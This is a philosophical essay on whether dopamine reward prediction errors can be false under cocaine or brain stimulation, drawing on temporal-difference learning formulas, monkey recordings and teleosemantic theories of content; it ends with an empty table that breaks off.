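# Can an error signal be false? Addictive drugs, brain stimulation and reward tampering

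## Error signals, and what it takes for one to be wrong

A reward prediction error is the difference between how good an outcome was and how good a learner expected it to be. Many animals learn from such errors, and so do AI systems trained by reinforcement, which try things and receive a numerical reward that marks the results as better or worse. In mammals the error appears to be carried by dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release over large parts of the brain. Those neurons normally fire a short burst when something turns out better than expected. Cocaine prolongs dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it, whether or not anything has gone well. If a rise in dopamine means that things are better than expected, and they are not, then the signal in a cocaine user's brain would seem to be false, much as a mistaken belief is false. But dopamine is a molecule,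 and it is fair to doubt that the release of a molecule can be true or false of anything.

The "error" in "prediction error" is a fault in the learner's prediction, and a signal that registers this fault is working as it should. Cocaine raises the question of whether the signal can also be at fault, by registering that a prediction was too low when it was correct.

### The formula and the recordings

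The standard account of this kind of learning needs only a few quantities. The reward signal, r, is the number (in an animal, the neural input) that registers how good the latest outcome was. Value, V, is the learner's stored prediction of the reward still to come from a situation. The reward prediction error, δ, is what the learner got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

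Here s is the situation the learner has just left and s′ the one it has entered. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner then uses the error to revise its prediction:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects at one go.

Suppose a monkey receives a drop of juice worth r = 1 in a situation where it expects nothing, so V = 0. No further reward follows, and α = 0.5. The first drop gives an error of 1, and V rises to 0.5. The second drop is the same size, but the monkey now half expects it, so the error is 0.5 and V rises to 0.75. At the third drop, the error is 0.25 and V reaches 0.875. If the juice keeps coming, the error keeps halving towards zero, and learning stops when the prediction matches the juice. If the juice doesn't arrive the fourth time,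 the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and V drops by half of that, to about 0.44.

So the size of the error depends on the expectation as much as on the juice, and the error tends to disappear as the learner comes to predict the juice. An error that learning can cancel in this way is called compensable. Researchers disagree about whether the error that cocaine produces is compensable.

The case for δ in the brain rests largely on recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys, which *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) linked to this mathematics. Most of the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or unexpectedly got juice. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. After several days of training, the neurons fired at the light instead and did not respond to the juice,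 which the monkey had come to expect. When the light came on but no juice followed, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come. Nothing in the surroundings marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

The formula gives the same pattern. For a fully trained monkey, V = 0 before the light comes on, because the monkey cannot tell when it will come, and V = 1 once it is on. For simplicity, we assume γ = 1.

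| Situation | δ at the light | δ when juice is due | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without a light | no light | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst at the juice |
| Light, then juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Burst at the light, none at the juice |
| Light, then no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst at the light, dip when the juice was due |

These neurons compare the juice that arrives with what was expected, in both amount and timing. If they only detected juice, they would have kept firing at it. In a further experiment, the burst returned when a fully expected drop of juice came half a second early or late.

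The burst also carries little detail. It did not differ between apple and juice, so its content does not include which reward arrived. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set it off, but novel stimuli did, for the first few presentations. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, separates the error signal proper from an earlier, briefer response to any striking stimulus, and from slower changes in dopamine that accompany movement and arousal. Only the fast response to reward, and to cues that predict reward, fits the formula well. Schultz also writes that drugs of abuse "hijack" the brain's reward mechanisms, and that artificial excitation of dopamine neurons seems to "mimic" a positive prediction error. Both words suggest a counterfeit signal, but they don't settle whether that signal is false.

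### Smoke and fire alarms

Some things that carry information cannot be false. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." If he had no measles, the spots did not mean measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell have what he called nonnatural meaning. They still mean that the bus is full when the conductor is mistaken and half the seats are empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that smoke naturally means fire only if there really is a fire. If the smoke comes from a fog machine, an onlooker who calls the fire brigade is mistaken, but the smoke is not false.

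When burnt toast sets off a fire alarm, the alarm is false because people installed it to signal fires and there is no fire. The toast doesn't change what the alarm is for. A signal can be false only if it has a correctness condition, meaning a state of affairs that must hold for the signal to be true. Something other than the signal's cause on a given occasion must determine that condition. Misrepresentation is then possible, because the signal can occur when the condition isn't met.

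Grice traced the standard to what people intend by their utterances. This doesn't help with dopamine, because nobody intends anything by it. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed to get the standard from a function instead. Feser (2010) explains the idea with Dretske's doorbell. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring still means that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. In Dretske's strict sense, one event indicates another only if the second really occurs, so nothing can indicate wrongly. A representation has the *function* of indicating something, and it can be wrong because things do not always perform their functions.

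A doorbell gets its function from the people who made it. For organs and neurons, most writers in this tradition appeal to natural selection. Roughly, the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. Theories that base meaning on functions of this sort are called teleosemantic. Dretske also thought that learning could confer functions. In his later account, as Stich summarises it, an internal state that indicates some condition acquires the function of indicating it when conditioning links the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition. Learning seems unlikely to give the dopamine signal its function in this way, because the signal itself drives conditioning if Schultz and colleagues interpret the recordings correctly. Its function would then have to come from something earlier, presumably evolution.

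Ruth Millikan, another founder of teleosemantics, put more weight on how a signal is used. On her view, a representation stands between a producer, the mechanism that sends it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives her example of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water, at which other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means danger, and a splash when there is no danger is false, whatever caused it. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same reasoning to monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the threats that each response helps the monkey survive.

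With dopamine, the producer is the midbrain circuitry that combines incoming reward with a change in prediction. The obvious consumers are the regions that receive the dopamine, such as the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps choose actions. According to Schultz and colleagues, the signal changes the strength of connections between neurons there, which is how the brain would update V, and also influences what the animal does next. A theory like Millikan's can be applied to both uses. The result is less obvious than with the beavers, because changing a connection is not a response to something in the animal's surroundings in the way that diving is a response to danger.

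### Better than expected, or cocaine

On the crudest causal theory, a signal represents whatever causes it. Unexpected juice causes a rise in dopamine, and so does cocaine. The signal would then mean "better than expected, or cocaine", and it would be true when it occurs in a cocaine user. Any other odd cause would also become part of the content, so the signal could never be false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The textbook case is someone who mistakes a small fox for a cat. A causal theory has to explain why her thought means "cat", which would make it false, rather than "cat or small fox", which would make it true. The causes that philosophers list as ones a theory must keep out of the content of such thoughts are often far-fetched. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories includes a dose of LSD and a set of well-placed microelectrodes, but for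 the dopamine signal, drugs and electrodes are the actual cases.

One reply is that only causes operating under normal conditions determine what a signal means, and a drugged brain is not in a normal condition. Jerry Fodor, who named the problem, found this insufficient. Even if the signal means "better than expected" under normal conditions, we still need an argument that it keeps that meaning under abnormal ones, because the question about cocaine arises only there.

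Appealing to function does better, at least against this "or". Past dopamine bursts helped animals because they accompanied better outcomes, and cocaine has no place in that explanation. But a second ambiguity remains. Whenever an ancestral burst accompanied a better outcome in the world, it also accompanied a reward input to the midbrain that exceeded the prediction, so selection for one was selection for the other. If the signal represents only that the input exceeded the prediction, then an electrode that creates such an input makes the signal true. Much therefore depends on whether an intervention acts on the outside event, the reward signal, the error signal (δ) or the stored value. δ is still the correct result of the subtraction when the intervention acts on the reward signal, but not when it acts on δ directly.

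Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's theory cannot escape this sort of problem. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, the content is determinate, but the signal can be wrong only in environments unlike the one in which the learner acquired it, whereas real learners make mistakes throughout. If a looser correlation is enough, the signal can easily be wrong, but a state that loosely indicates flies also loosely indicates prey and small dark specks, and nothing determines which of them it represents. Cocaine seems to me a comparatively easy case for the strict version if we apply it to evolution instead of learning, since refined cocaine and implanted electrodes are very unlike anything in the ancestral environment. Buckner's own proposal ties content to the learner's capacity to detect and correct its mistakes, so it would matter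 a great deal whether learning can cancel the drug's effect.

Mendelovici (2012) raises a different objection in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, arguing that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty with states that misrepresent in the same way every time. Her chief example is the possibility that nothing is really coloured, in which case our experiences of colour would always have been wrong. Cocaine also raises the dopamine signal reliably, but that signal has long accompanied real juice and real apples, and a theory that looks to history can use this. There is no solution that everyone accepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories.

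### False, true or neither

Dretske's own test case allows three different verdicts on the same facts. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so steer them down into oxygen-free sediment, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, the signal that led them there was false. But one can equally well say that the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the signal was accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories also allows a third view, that a magnet in a bacterium represents nothing.

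The same choice arises for dopamine in a cocaine user. If the dopamine signal means that the outcome was better than predicted, it is false when the outcome was no better than predicted. Calling it false therefore requires that the signal be about the outcome itself, and that there be an independent measure of how good the outcome was.

There are two reasons to accept the second verdict, that the signal is true. The first depends on how value is measured. Schultz argues in his review that dopamine neurons respond to subjective value, meaning what a reward is worth to the animal as its choices reveal it. Cocaine is often pleasant, and on this measure a dose may be better than expected, which would make the signal true. (Schultz leaves drugs of abuse out of the rewards that the theory covers because they do not clearly serve welfare or evolutionary fitness, but that is to choose a different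 measure.) The second reason depends on giving the signal the nearby content. If it means only "more reward input than predicted", it is true whenever the input exceeded the prediction, whatever supplied that input.

The third verdict is that the signal is neither true nor false. It might only cause changes in the brain, with no more content than a hormone that makes bones grow. Or it might have a kind of content that can't be true or false. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, distinguishes indicative (or descriptive) contents, which are correct when the world matches them, from imperative (or directive) ones, which are satisfied when someone or something changes the world to match. The order "Shut the door" may be foolish, but it can't be false in the way the statement "The door is shut" can. If a burst of dopamine means "raise the prediction", then a burst caused by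 cocaine is a bad instruction rather than a false statement.

Cocaine plainly makes something go wrong, but that does not show that it makes a signal false. A failing heart also malfunctions, yet nothing about it is false, because indicating things is not part of a heart's function. A signal can also be false without any malfunction. If a dark pellet is flicked past a frog, the frog will shoot out its tongue. Its eyes are working properly, but if their signal means "food here", as Millikan holds, the signal is false. A broken device can also give a true signal, as when a fire alarm with a jammed circuit happens to be ringing while the kitchen burns. Cocaine keeps dopamine acting on its targets for longer than it otherwise would. A pharmacologist can establish that without any theory of meaning, and it would be just as much of an interference if dopamine represented nothing. To show that the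 interference produces a falsehood, one has to know what the signal represents.

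## What a reward prediction error says, on the main accounts

### A comparison and an instruction

Nicholas Shea gives the fullest account of what the dopamine signal means in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014). He argues that the signal has both descriptive and directive content. Its descriptive content is that the stored prediction of an action's average reward "differs from the current feedback, and by how much". Its directive content is that the brain should raise or lower the prediction in proportion to that difference. Millikan calls representations with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Her standard example is the honeybee's dance, which means both that there is nectar in a certain place and that the other bees should fly there.

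A signal is "meta-representational" if it concerns the content of another representation. For example, the remark that a map puts a bridge too far north concerns the map's content, while the remark that the map is torn does not. Shea counts a signal as a meta-representation only if the content of another representation figures in its correctness condition. The error signal δ meets this test as long as V is itself a representation, because whether δ is correct depends on how much reward V predicts. The signal only needs to have conditions under which it is correct, so neither the neurons nor the animal need have a concept of prediction.

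Shea works with a simplified learner that chooses between actions and gets any reward at once, so the error is just δ = r − V. His wording amounts to saying that the signal means this outcome differed from the prediction, which can be true even when the prediction was right. Suppose one action is to press a lever that gives two drops of juice half the time and nothing the other half. The right prediction is one drop, but a learner that has reached it still gets an error of +1 or −1 at every press. On Shea's wording the signal is true every time, whereas if it meant that the prediction was mistaken, it would be false every time even though nothing has gone wrong.

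The burst does less well as an instruction. With a learning rate of 0.1, a win raises V from 1 to 1.1, which is further from the right answer. Following such instructions still helps in the long run, because wins and losses roughly cancel out. But even in a healthy brain, the same burst can be accurate as a description and unhelpful as an instruction.

### What counts as current feedback

On Shea's account, a dopamine burst is false unless current feedback exceeds the prediction by the amount the burst indicates. Whether drugs and electrodes cause false bursts therefore depends on what "current feedback" refers to. On an input reading, it is the reward signal r. On an event reading, it is the kind of event that r evolved to register, such as juice in the mouth. On a benefit reading, it is the good that the event does the animal, such as the energy it gets from the juice, which presumably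 explains why animals evolved to register juice.

The reward r, the event and its benefit ordinarily match. One drop of juice gives r = 1, and we can also assign the event and its benefit a value of 1 each. Interference makes these values differ. A burst of size d is true if the feedback minus the prediction equals d. In the cases below, the animal's initial prediction is 0 and γ = 1.

A drink with a calorie-free sweetener interferes only with the outside event. If r evolved to register sweetness, then r = 1 and the event also counts as 1, but the benefit is 0. With a predicted reward of 0, the midbrain computes an error of 1 − 0 = 1. This error is correct if the feedback is the input or the event, and false if the feedback is the benefit.

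Now suppose an electrode raises r to 1 while nothing else happens to the animal. The midbrain again computes 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct as a measure of how far the input exceeded the prediction. But the event and the benefit are both 0, so neither exceeded the prediction, and on those readings the burst is false.

If the electrode acts directly on the dopamine neurons, r stays at 0 and the subtraction should give 0, but the neurons fire as though it had given 1. This burst is false however one interprets "feedback". An electrode might also enlarge a genuine burst, so that a drop of juice worth 1 produces a signal of 3. The signal would then have the correct direction but overstate the size of the difference.

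Stored value is more complicated, because it enters the full formula twice. Suppose some interference has raised the value of a red room from 0 to 1, although nothing good ever happens there. When the animal enters from a corridor with a value of 0, δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When it leaves without a reward, into another corridor with a value of 0, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The negative error is true on every reading, because the room's value predicted 1, the animal got 0, and the signal correctly indicates that the prediction was too high.

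The positive error on the way in is harder to judge, and Shea's simplified learner doesn't help, because it never moves from one situation to the next. If "feedback" covers r plus whatever reward the brain now predicts, the comparison is correct. If it covers the events or benefits that are actually coming, the burst is false, because there are none.

| Where the interference acts | δ | Feedback as reward input | Feedback as event | Feedback as benefit |
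|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event (sweetener) | +1 | True | True | False |
| Reward signal, r | +1 | True | False | False |
| Error signal, δ | +1 | False | False | False |
| Stored value of the place entered | +1 | True | False | False |
| Stored value of the place left | −1 | True | True | True |

The brain may still contain a falsehood when the entry in the input column is "true". Many large buildings have a panel that shows which smoke detector has gone off. If burnt toast sets off the detector on the third floor, the panel correctly shows that the detector is on, but the detector's signal that there is a fire is false. Similarly, if r represents juice or food, an electrode that acts on r may leave δ true and make r false, so on the input reading the mistake occurs one step closer to the senses.

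A "false" in the event column can also occur without interference. If a light has reliably led to juice and the experimenter then stops the juice for good, the burst at the light is false on the event reading until the monkey's predictions adjust. A single missed drop would not make the burst false, because the prediction is about the average. Every learner that relies on stored predictions will have false errors of this kind whenever its surroundings change.

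The recordings count somewhat against a narrow version of the event reading. The burst does not differ between apple and juice, so the event would have to be something as general as "a rewarding event", and it is hard to say what such events share except the input they cause or the good they do. Shea, replying to reviewers, discusses a related case, a signal that might mean "fly" or only "little black thing". He writes that early signals of this sort usually serve several purposes, which favours the less ambitious content. Dopamine serves at least two purposes, learning and the guidance of current action, for every kind of reward, so the same reasoning gives the input reading some support. However, an animal gains nothing by predicting its own neural input unless that input goes with food, water and the like, so an explanation of why the mechanism exists has to mention them, which counts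 against the input reading.

It is also unclear how much a false content would explain. In Shea's view, correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Patients with delusions, for example, suffer partly because they misrepresent the world. But in a reply to critics, Shea says that with brain lesions or priming, the physical vehicle of a representation explains behaviour, not its content. Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons looks like a similar case, because we can describe how it works without mentioning content. The current releases dopamine, dopamine strengthens connections, and the animal returns to the lever.

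However, the animal goes wrong in a particular way. It treats the lever much as it would treat one that had given it juice, rather than freezing or convulsing. To explain this, we have to say that the brain uses the artificial burst as it uses the bursts that follow unexpected rewards. A defender of Shea would say that this use gives the burst its content, while a sceptic would describe it as one more causal effect.

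### What the updating is for

A theory like Millikan's approaches the ambiguity in "feedback" by looking at the signal's consumer. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, set out her model in a form that fits prediction errors well. The consumer, which they call the receiver, has the function of bringing about some effect. Its success depends on a state of the world that it cannot observe, so it can only respond to a signal from a sender. If the receiver does better by responding to the signal than it would have done without it, the teleosemantic view explains this by a relation between the signal and the hidden state. That relation is the signal's descriptive content, and the effect the signal helps to bring about is its directive content.

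Pain and Mann write about predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input at many levels and corrects its models of the world when the predictions fail. An error signal passes from a lower level to the one above. It describes the difference between what the higher level predicted and what the lower level received, and it directs the higher level to revise its model or to act. Pain and Mann present this as a generalisation of Shea's account, since his learner tracks only expected reward, whereas theirs tracks many quantities. They also note that Shea is writing about signals that neuroscientists have found, while their own claims depend on the brain turning out to contain such a hierarchy.

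For dopamine, the receiver is the set of connections that store V, and its job is to revise those connections. What must hold for it to do that job normally? Pain and Mann consider two descriptions of what a predictive model is for: keeping prediction error low in the long run, and representing the world accurately. Following the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, they treat the two as coinciding in practice, because a model can't keep predicting its input well without matching whatever causes that input.

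Artificial reward breaks this link. If an electrode sets r to 1 whenever a rat presses a lever that gives no food, the lever's value climbs towards 1 and the error shrinks towards zero, as they would with real food. If the function of the updating mechanism is to keep error low, it is working well, and each burst along the way correctly signalled the remaining gap. But if its function is to predict food, it has got steadily worse, and each burst was false. So the consumer account turns the ambiguity in "current feedback" into a question about the function of learning.

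Millikan holds that a beaver's splash means danger because danger is what made diving worthwhile, and she would presumably treat the burst the same way. Raising a prediction helped past animals when an action had brought more food than they predicted, so the burst should mean that an action has done so. Pain and Mann suggest a similar view when they say that content relates a signal to the external circumstances on which success depends. Elsewhere, they define the content of an error as the difference between predicted and actual sensory input. An electrode can supply sensory input, so on that definition an artificial burst could be true. A consumer theorist who wants the artificial burst to be false therefore has to define its content by external circumstances. The theorist must then decide which circumstances count, which is difficult because the explanation of past success includes the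 juice, the energy it provided and the offspring that survived as a result. Whether the burst is false for the sweetened drink depends on that choice.

Pain and Mann also answer an objection about the order of explanation. A meta-representation must be about a representation that already exists. If a prediction represents something only because of learning from errors, the error signal can't have been about the prediction's content from the start. They reply that errors keep a model accurate, but that the model has content because its structure resembles the world's, as a map's does. Some of the model's structure may be innate. This reply may well work for a rich model of the surroundings. It helps less with V, which in the simple learner is a single number for each action and so has hardly any structure to resemble anything. V would have to get its content elsewhere, perhaps from its use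 in choosing between actions or from what learning gradually fits it to predict.

### Learners that detect their own mistakes

Buckner's theory centres on the idea that learning fits a representation to its object. He calls the theory forward-looking because a representation's content depends on how learning would revise it, not on how it arose. Roughly, a representation means whatever property it would probably come to indicate better if properly functioning error correction kept revising it in the learner's present environment. An animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these fail to appear, it has evidence of a mistake, and it may give more weight to quacking in future. Its representation means "duck" even while decoys still fool it, because revision is making it a better indicator of ducks.

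Buckner answers the objection that this is circular by arguing that the animal can recognise a mistake without knowing where its representation is heading. It compares its current predictions only with its current inputs, so no one has to tell it that the thing is not a duck. This reply assumes that the comparison is sound, but interference with reward corrupts the comparison or one of the things compared.

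The theory applies first to V, because learning revises V. In the earlier example, the rat's lever sets r to 1, so learning will raise the lever's value to 1 and leave it there. If the rat's environment includes such levers, learning seems to be leading V to indicate reward input from any source, including electrical current. The lever's high value would then be correct, and so would the bursts that produced it. Buckner's requirement that error correction function properly doesn't obviously rule this out, because both the subtraction and the revision are working as usual.

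The requirement does help when the electrode acts on δ directly. If each press produces a burst of exactly 1, however high V already is, then with α = 0.5, V rises to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on without limit. Because V never settles, it would have no forward-looking content without the requirement. With it, we can ask what V would have come to indicate if the error signal had been sound. But we then need a standard for a sound error signal, and the obvious candidate is what such signals did for the animal's ancestors. So when the error signal itself is corrupt, the theory seems to need the appeal to the past that Buckner wanted to avoid.

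More of Buckner's theory survives if the learner has several ways to check its predictions. Buckner assigns content at the level of the whole animal, which predicts many things besides reward. A rat that stimulates itself and stays hungry has some evidence that the lever is not like food. If this evidence can revise V, learning may still be bringing V closer to tracking food, and the artificial bursts would be misleading. If V responds only to δ, the evidence cannot correct it. A decoy can be detected because it lacks some of the many features ducks have, but r is a single number, and the simple learner has nothing to compare it with. Buckner sets aside models in which an outside signal indicates whether the learner was right, arguing that whoever supplies the signal has already done the work that a theory of content should explain. Reward from fixed circuits in the brain is uncomfortably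 close to such a signal. He also suggests that simple conditioning may involve a more basic kind of content than the flexible learning his theory covers, so he need not regard the simple learner as a counterexample.

### Reward as evidence

An agent that could compare its reward with other evidence would be in a better position, and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that we are such agents. The proposal responds to a puzzle about what in humans corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. Reward is supposed to be both a simple, innate signal that drives learning and what the agent is ultimately after. If the innate signal fills both roles, then love and science are only means to more of it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If instead reward consists in achieving goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, it is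 unclear how we could have learnt those goals without already having something to aim at.

De Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value and which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this with sight. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Likewise, the value estimate V would be about basic value, not the reward signal r. A manufactured reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it came from can discount it. Other information can change V without any new reward, as when a person who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

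In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of doing a in situation s and ending up in s′. The agent never observes θ. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on what it did, what happened and θ, and it can use Bayes' rule to work out which values of θ are likely. It can also do something much simpler, and feed each observation o into the ordinary learning rule in place of r. De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for this to work. The signal must be unbiased, which means that on average it equals the basic value of the step just taken:

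E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true value of the parameter. The signal can vary widely on single occasions, provided that its errors average out. If eating an apple has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, V will settle on 1 as long as the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. The condition fails when the signal is systematically wrong. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a sweet has a basic value of 0.2 and always gives a signal of 1. V rises to 1 and the error falls to zero. Learning has then compensated fully, but the estimate is 0.8 too high, and there are no further errors to reveal this.

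The comparison with illusions therefore holds for only one of the two learners, the one that uses the ordinary learning rule. That learner cannot take the electrode into account, so it raises V after any positive error, much as a straight stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. A Bayesian agent whose model of the world includes electrodes can attribute a burst of reward to the electrode and leave its estimate of basic value unchanged. De Font-Reaulx says that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not wirehead, because it would be misleading itself about its own target. That seems right for the Bayesian agent. How closely humans resemble that agent when the reward is strong and arrives in the midbrain is an empirical question.

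On this view, a manufactured r would be like the retinal signal in a visual illusion. The retinal signal is a normal effect of the light, and the error is in the brain's estimate. Similarly, r would be misleading but not false, and the falsehood would lie in V. One could still call δ false if it means that the step was worth more than V predicted. This would be a fourth way to understand "current feedback", as the basic value of what has just happened.

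Either way, manufactured reward can mislead only if there is a fact for it to mislead about. De Font-Reaulx denies that he is committed to value as a feature of the world. For him, basic value is whatever quantity plays a certain role in motivating the agent. His example is Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain Kurt's behaviour completely even if nothing is holy. He says it is a further question whether anything makes an agent's estimates of value accurate. But if nothing does, the estimate that cocaine produces is no more mistaken than the one that bread produces, and the contrast with the optical illusion disappears.

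A related proposal is to derive the missing fact from the rewards themselves. It defines a person's values as the consistent valuation, if there is one, that most compactly explains the rewards the person's brain receives. For example, a rat avoids very salty water until its body is short of salt, then seeks it out. We could say that the rat's values changed, or that it valued a steady level of salt all along. Under this proposal, the more compact description is preferable. Drug rewards would be unreliable data about a person's values if they fitted badly with the person's other rewards.

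This account has the advantage of needing no value beyond the data, but its verdict depends on how much of the data comes from the drug. If someone has taken cocaine twice, those two rewards are outliers. But if their strongest rewards have come from cocaine for ten years, the most compact valuation may well include it, and the next dose would then be good evidence of what they value. Some users say they simply like the drug, while others say it hijacks them. De Font-Reaulx avoids making value depend on drug history by holding that basic value never changes, only the evidence about it, but this leaves open what determines basic value.

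### Evaluations and triggers

All the accounts so far treat the error signal, or the prediction it revises, as something that can be accurate or inaccurate. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, agrees that error signals are about something but denies that they represent it. In her view they are evaluations that register a mismatch between a prediction and what happened, and unlike beliefs they are not supposed to match the world. She has several objections to Shea's account in particular. A representation can only be true or false, whereas a prediction may be slightly or wildly off, and the size of the error matters for correcting it. The supposed instruction is optional, since the brain may ignore an error that is small or that it treats as unreliable. And the brain sends no error signal when the prediction was right, though a representation of the prediction's accuracy should cover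 that case too.

The last of these objections would also imply that a fire alarm can't be false, since a fire alarm never rings to announce that there is no fire. Dopamine neurons also keep firing at their resting rate when a fully expected reward arrives, so they arguably do signal an error of zero. The objection about degrees doesn't take into account the second half of Shea's formula, "and by how much". "The tank is five litres short" is either true or false, and a mechanic can still use it to work out how much to add. The point about optional instructions is stronger, though perhaps less so for dopamine than for perception. Under the standard rule, an error δ always changes V by αδ, though α can vary.

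Figdor holds that an evaluation can be a misevaluation, when the difference it encodes is not the actual difference. It may encode a difference where there is none, which she likens to a hallucination, or one that is too large or too small. (She calls the exaggerated ones pessimistic, because they overstate how wrong the prediction was. This is confusing in the case of reward, where an exaggerated positive error makes the animal expect too much.) An electrode in the dopamine neurons therefore produces a misevaluation. An electrode that acts on r does not, because she measures the actual difference between the prediction and the input. These verdicts match the input column of the table, with "misevaluation" in place of "false". Anyone who accepts her distinction can say that a burst produced by an electrode in the dopamine neurons is not false, but must still say that it is wrong by a definite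 amount.

A more thorough sceptic would deny that the signal has any content, and Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, supplies part of the argument. The challenge, posed by the philosopher William Ramsey, is to say what a state must do in a system to count as a representation and not merely as a cause. Ward takes it up for states that direct what a system does. In her view, such a state represents an outcome only if it can help to bring that outcome about through different behaviours as circumstances require. Activity in the premotor cortex, which plans movements, can produce a grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions, so it can represent grasping. A motor neuron in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract in only one way, by releasing its chemical transmitter, so it triggers the contraction without representing it, just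 as a heartbeat moves blood without being an instruction to distribute oxygen.

By this test, the instruction in Shea's account looks doubtful. If the outcome is a change in V, the burst seems to produce it in only one way, through dopamine's effect on connections between neurons. It does this at many connections at once, but a motor neuron also acts on its muscle at many junctions, and Ward does not think that these usually count as different behaviours. A monkey can pursue a more distant outcome, such as getting more juice, in many ways, but Ward also requires that fine differences in the state make fine differences to the outcome. States of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced help in throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing it because they contribute to so many other actions. A burst that is the same for apple and for juice likewise seems not to represent getting juice.

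Another tradition, which goes back to David Lewis's work on signalling, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. On this view, a signal is directive to the extent that its receiver always responds to it in the same way, so a prediction error that automatically revises V would be about as directive as a signal can get. Ward objects that this would make the heartbeat a command too. She grants that her own test would disqualify much of what neuroscientists now call representation, and regards this as a merit.

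Without the instruction, the burst still carries a description, which could be false. Ramsey separately argues that simple detectors have no descriptive content. The immune system responds reliably to infections, and nobody supposes that it represents them. Ward takes no side on this, and other philosophers think Ramsey dismisses detectors too quickly. The recordings from monkeys showed that the dopamine signal is not a simple detector of reward, but that may not be enough to make it a representation. The arm of a balance also tilts according to the difference between two weights, and it represents that difference only because someone uses it to weigh things. A sceptic about dopamine would have to argue that the connections storing V don't use the burst in any comparable sense, and that the burst merely changes them, as the heavier weight moves the arm.

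## Cocaine: an error that learning may not cancel

After a dopamine neuron releases dopamine, proteins called transporters pump most of it back into the cell, which ends the signal. Cocaine blocks the transporters, so the dopamine stays outside the cell longer and builds up. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, point out that the drug slows the neurons' firing, partly because the extra dopamine acts on receptors through which the neurons inhibit themselves.

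Cocaine therefore acts after the subtraction that gives the reward prediction error. The midbrain might compute an error of 0.3 and fire accordingly, while the striatum receives as much dopamine as an error of 0.5 would normally bring. In this section, δ stands for the error that matches the dopamine received, 0.5 in this example, because that dopamine changes V. One could also say that the neurons still send an accurate signal and the drug corrupts it on the way.

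Cocaine's effect on learning depends on whether the drug multiplies the error or adds to it. If cocaine multiplied every error by 1.5, a fully predicted dose would still give an error of 1.5 × 0 = 0. A rat would learn faster but arrive at the same value. However, dopamine neurons also release a little dopamine at rest, and cocaine makes that linger too, so the drug probably adds something even when the error is zero.

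### A floor under the error

The neuroscientist David Redish built an influential model of addiction on the idea of an addition. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, divides the effect of a dose into two parts. One is an ordinary reward, r, which explains why people enjoy the drug when they first take it. The other is a surge of dopamine, D, which the drug produces directly. Apart from a refinement about delays, the error is then:

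δ = max{r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

"Max" selects the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. The drug adds D to the usual error, and the result can never fall below D, however well the learner predicts the dose. Redish therefore calls the surge "noncompensable."

Suppose r = 1, D = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and nothing follows the dose, so V(s′) = 0. The table compares ten doses of cocaine with ten drops of juice worth 1 each and ten helpings of an ordinary reward worth 1.2 each. The last column gives r − V, the amount by which the reward input from the cocaine really exceeded the prediction.

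| Dose | V after juice (r = 1) | V after ordinary reward (r = 1.2) | V after cocaine | δ from cocaine | r − V for cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
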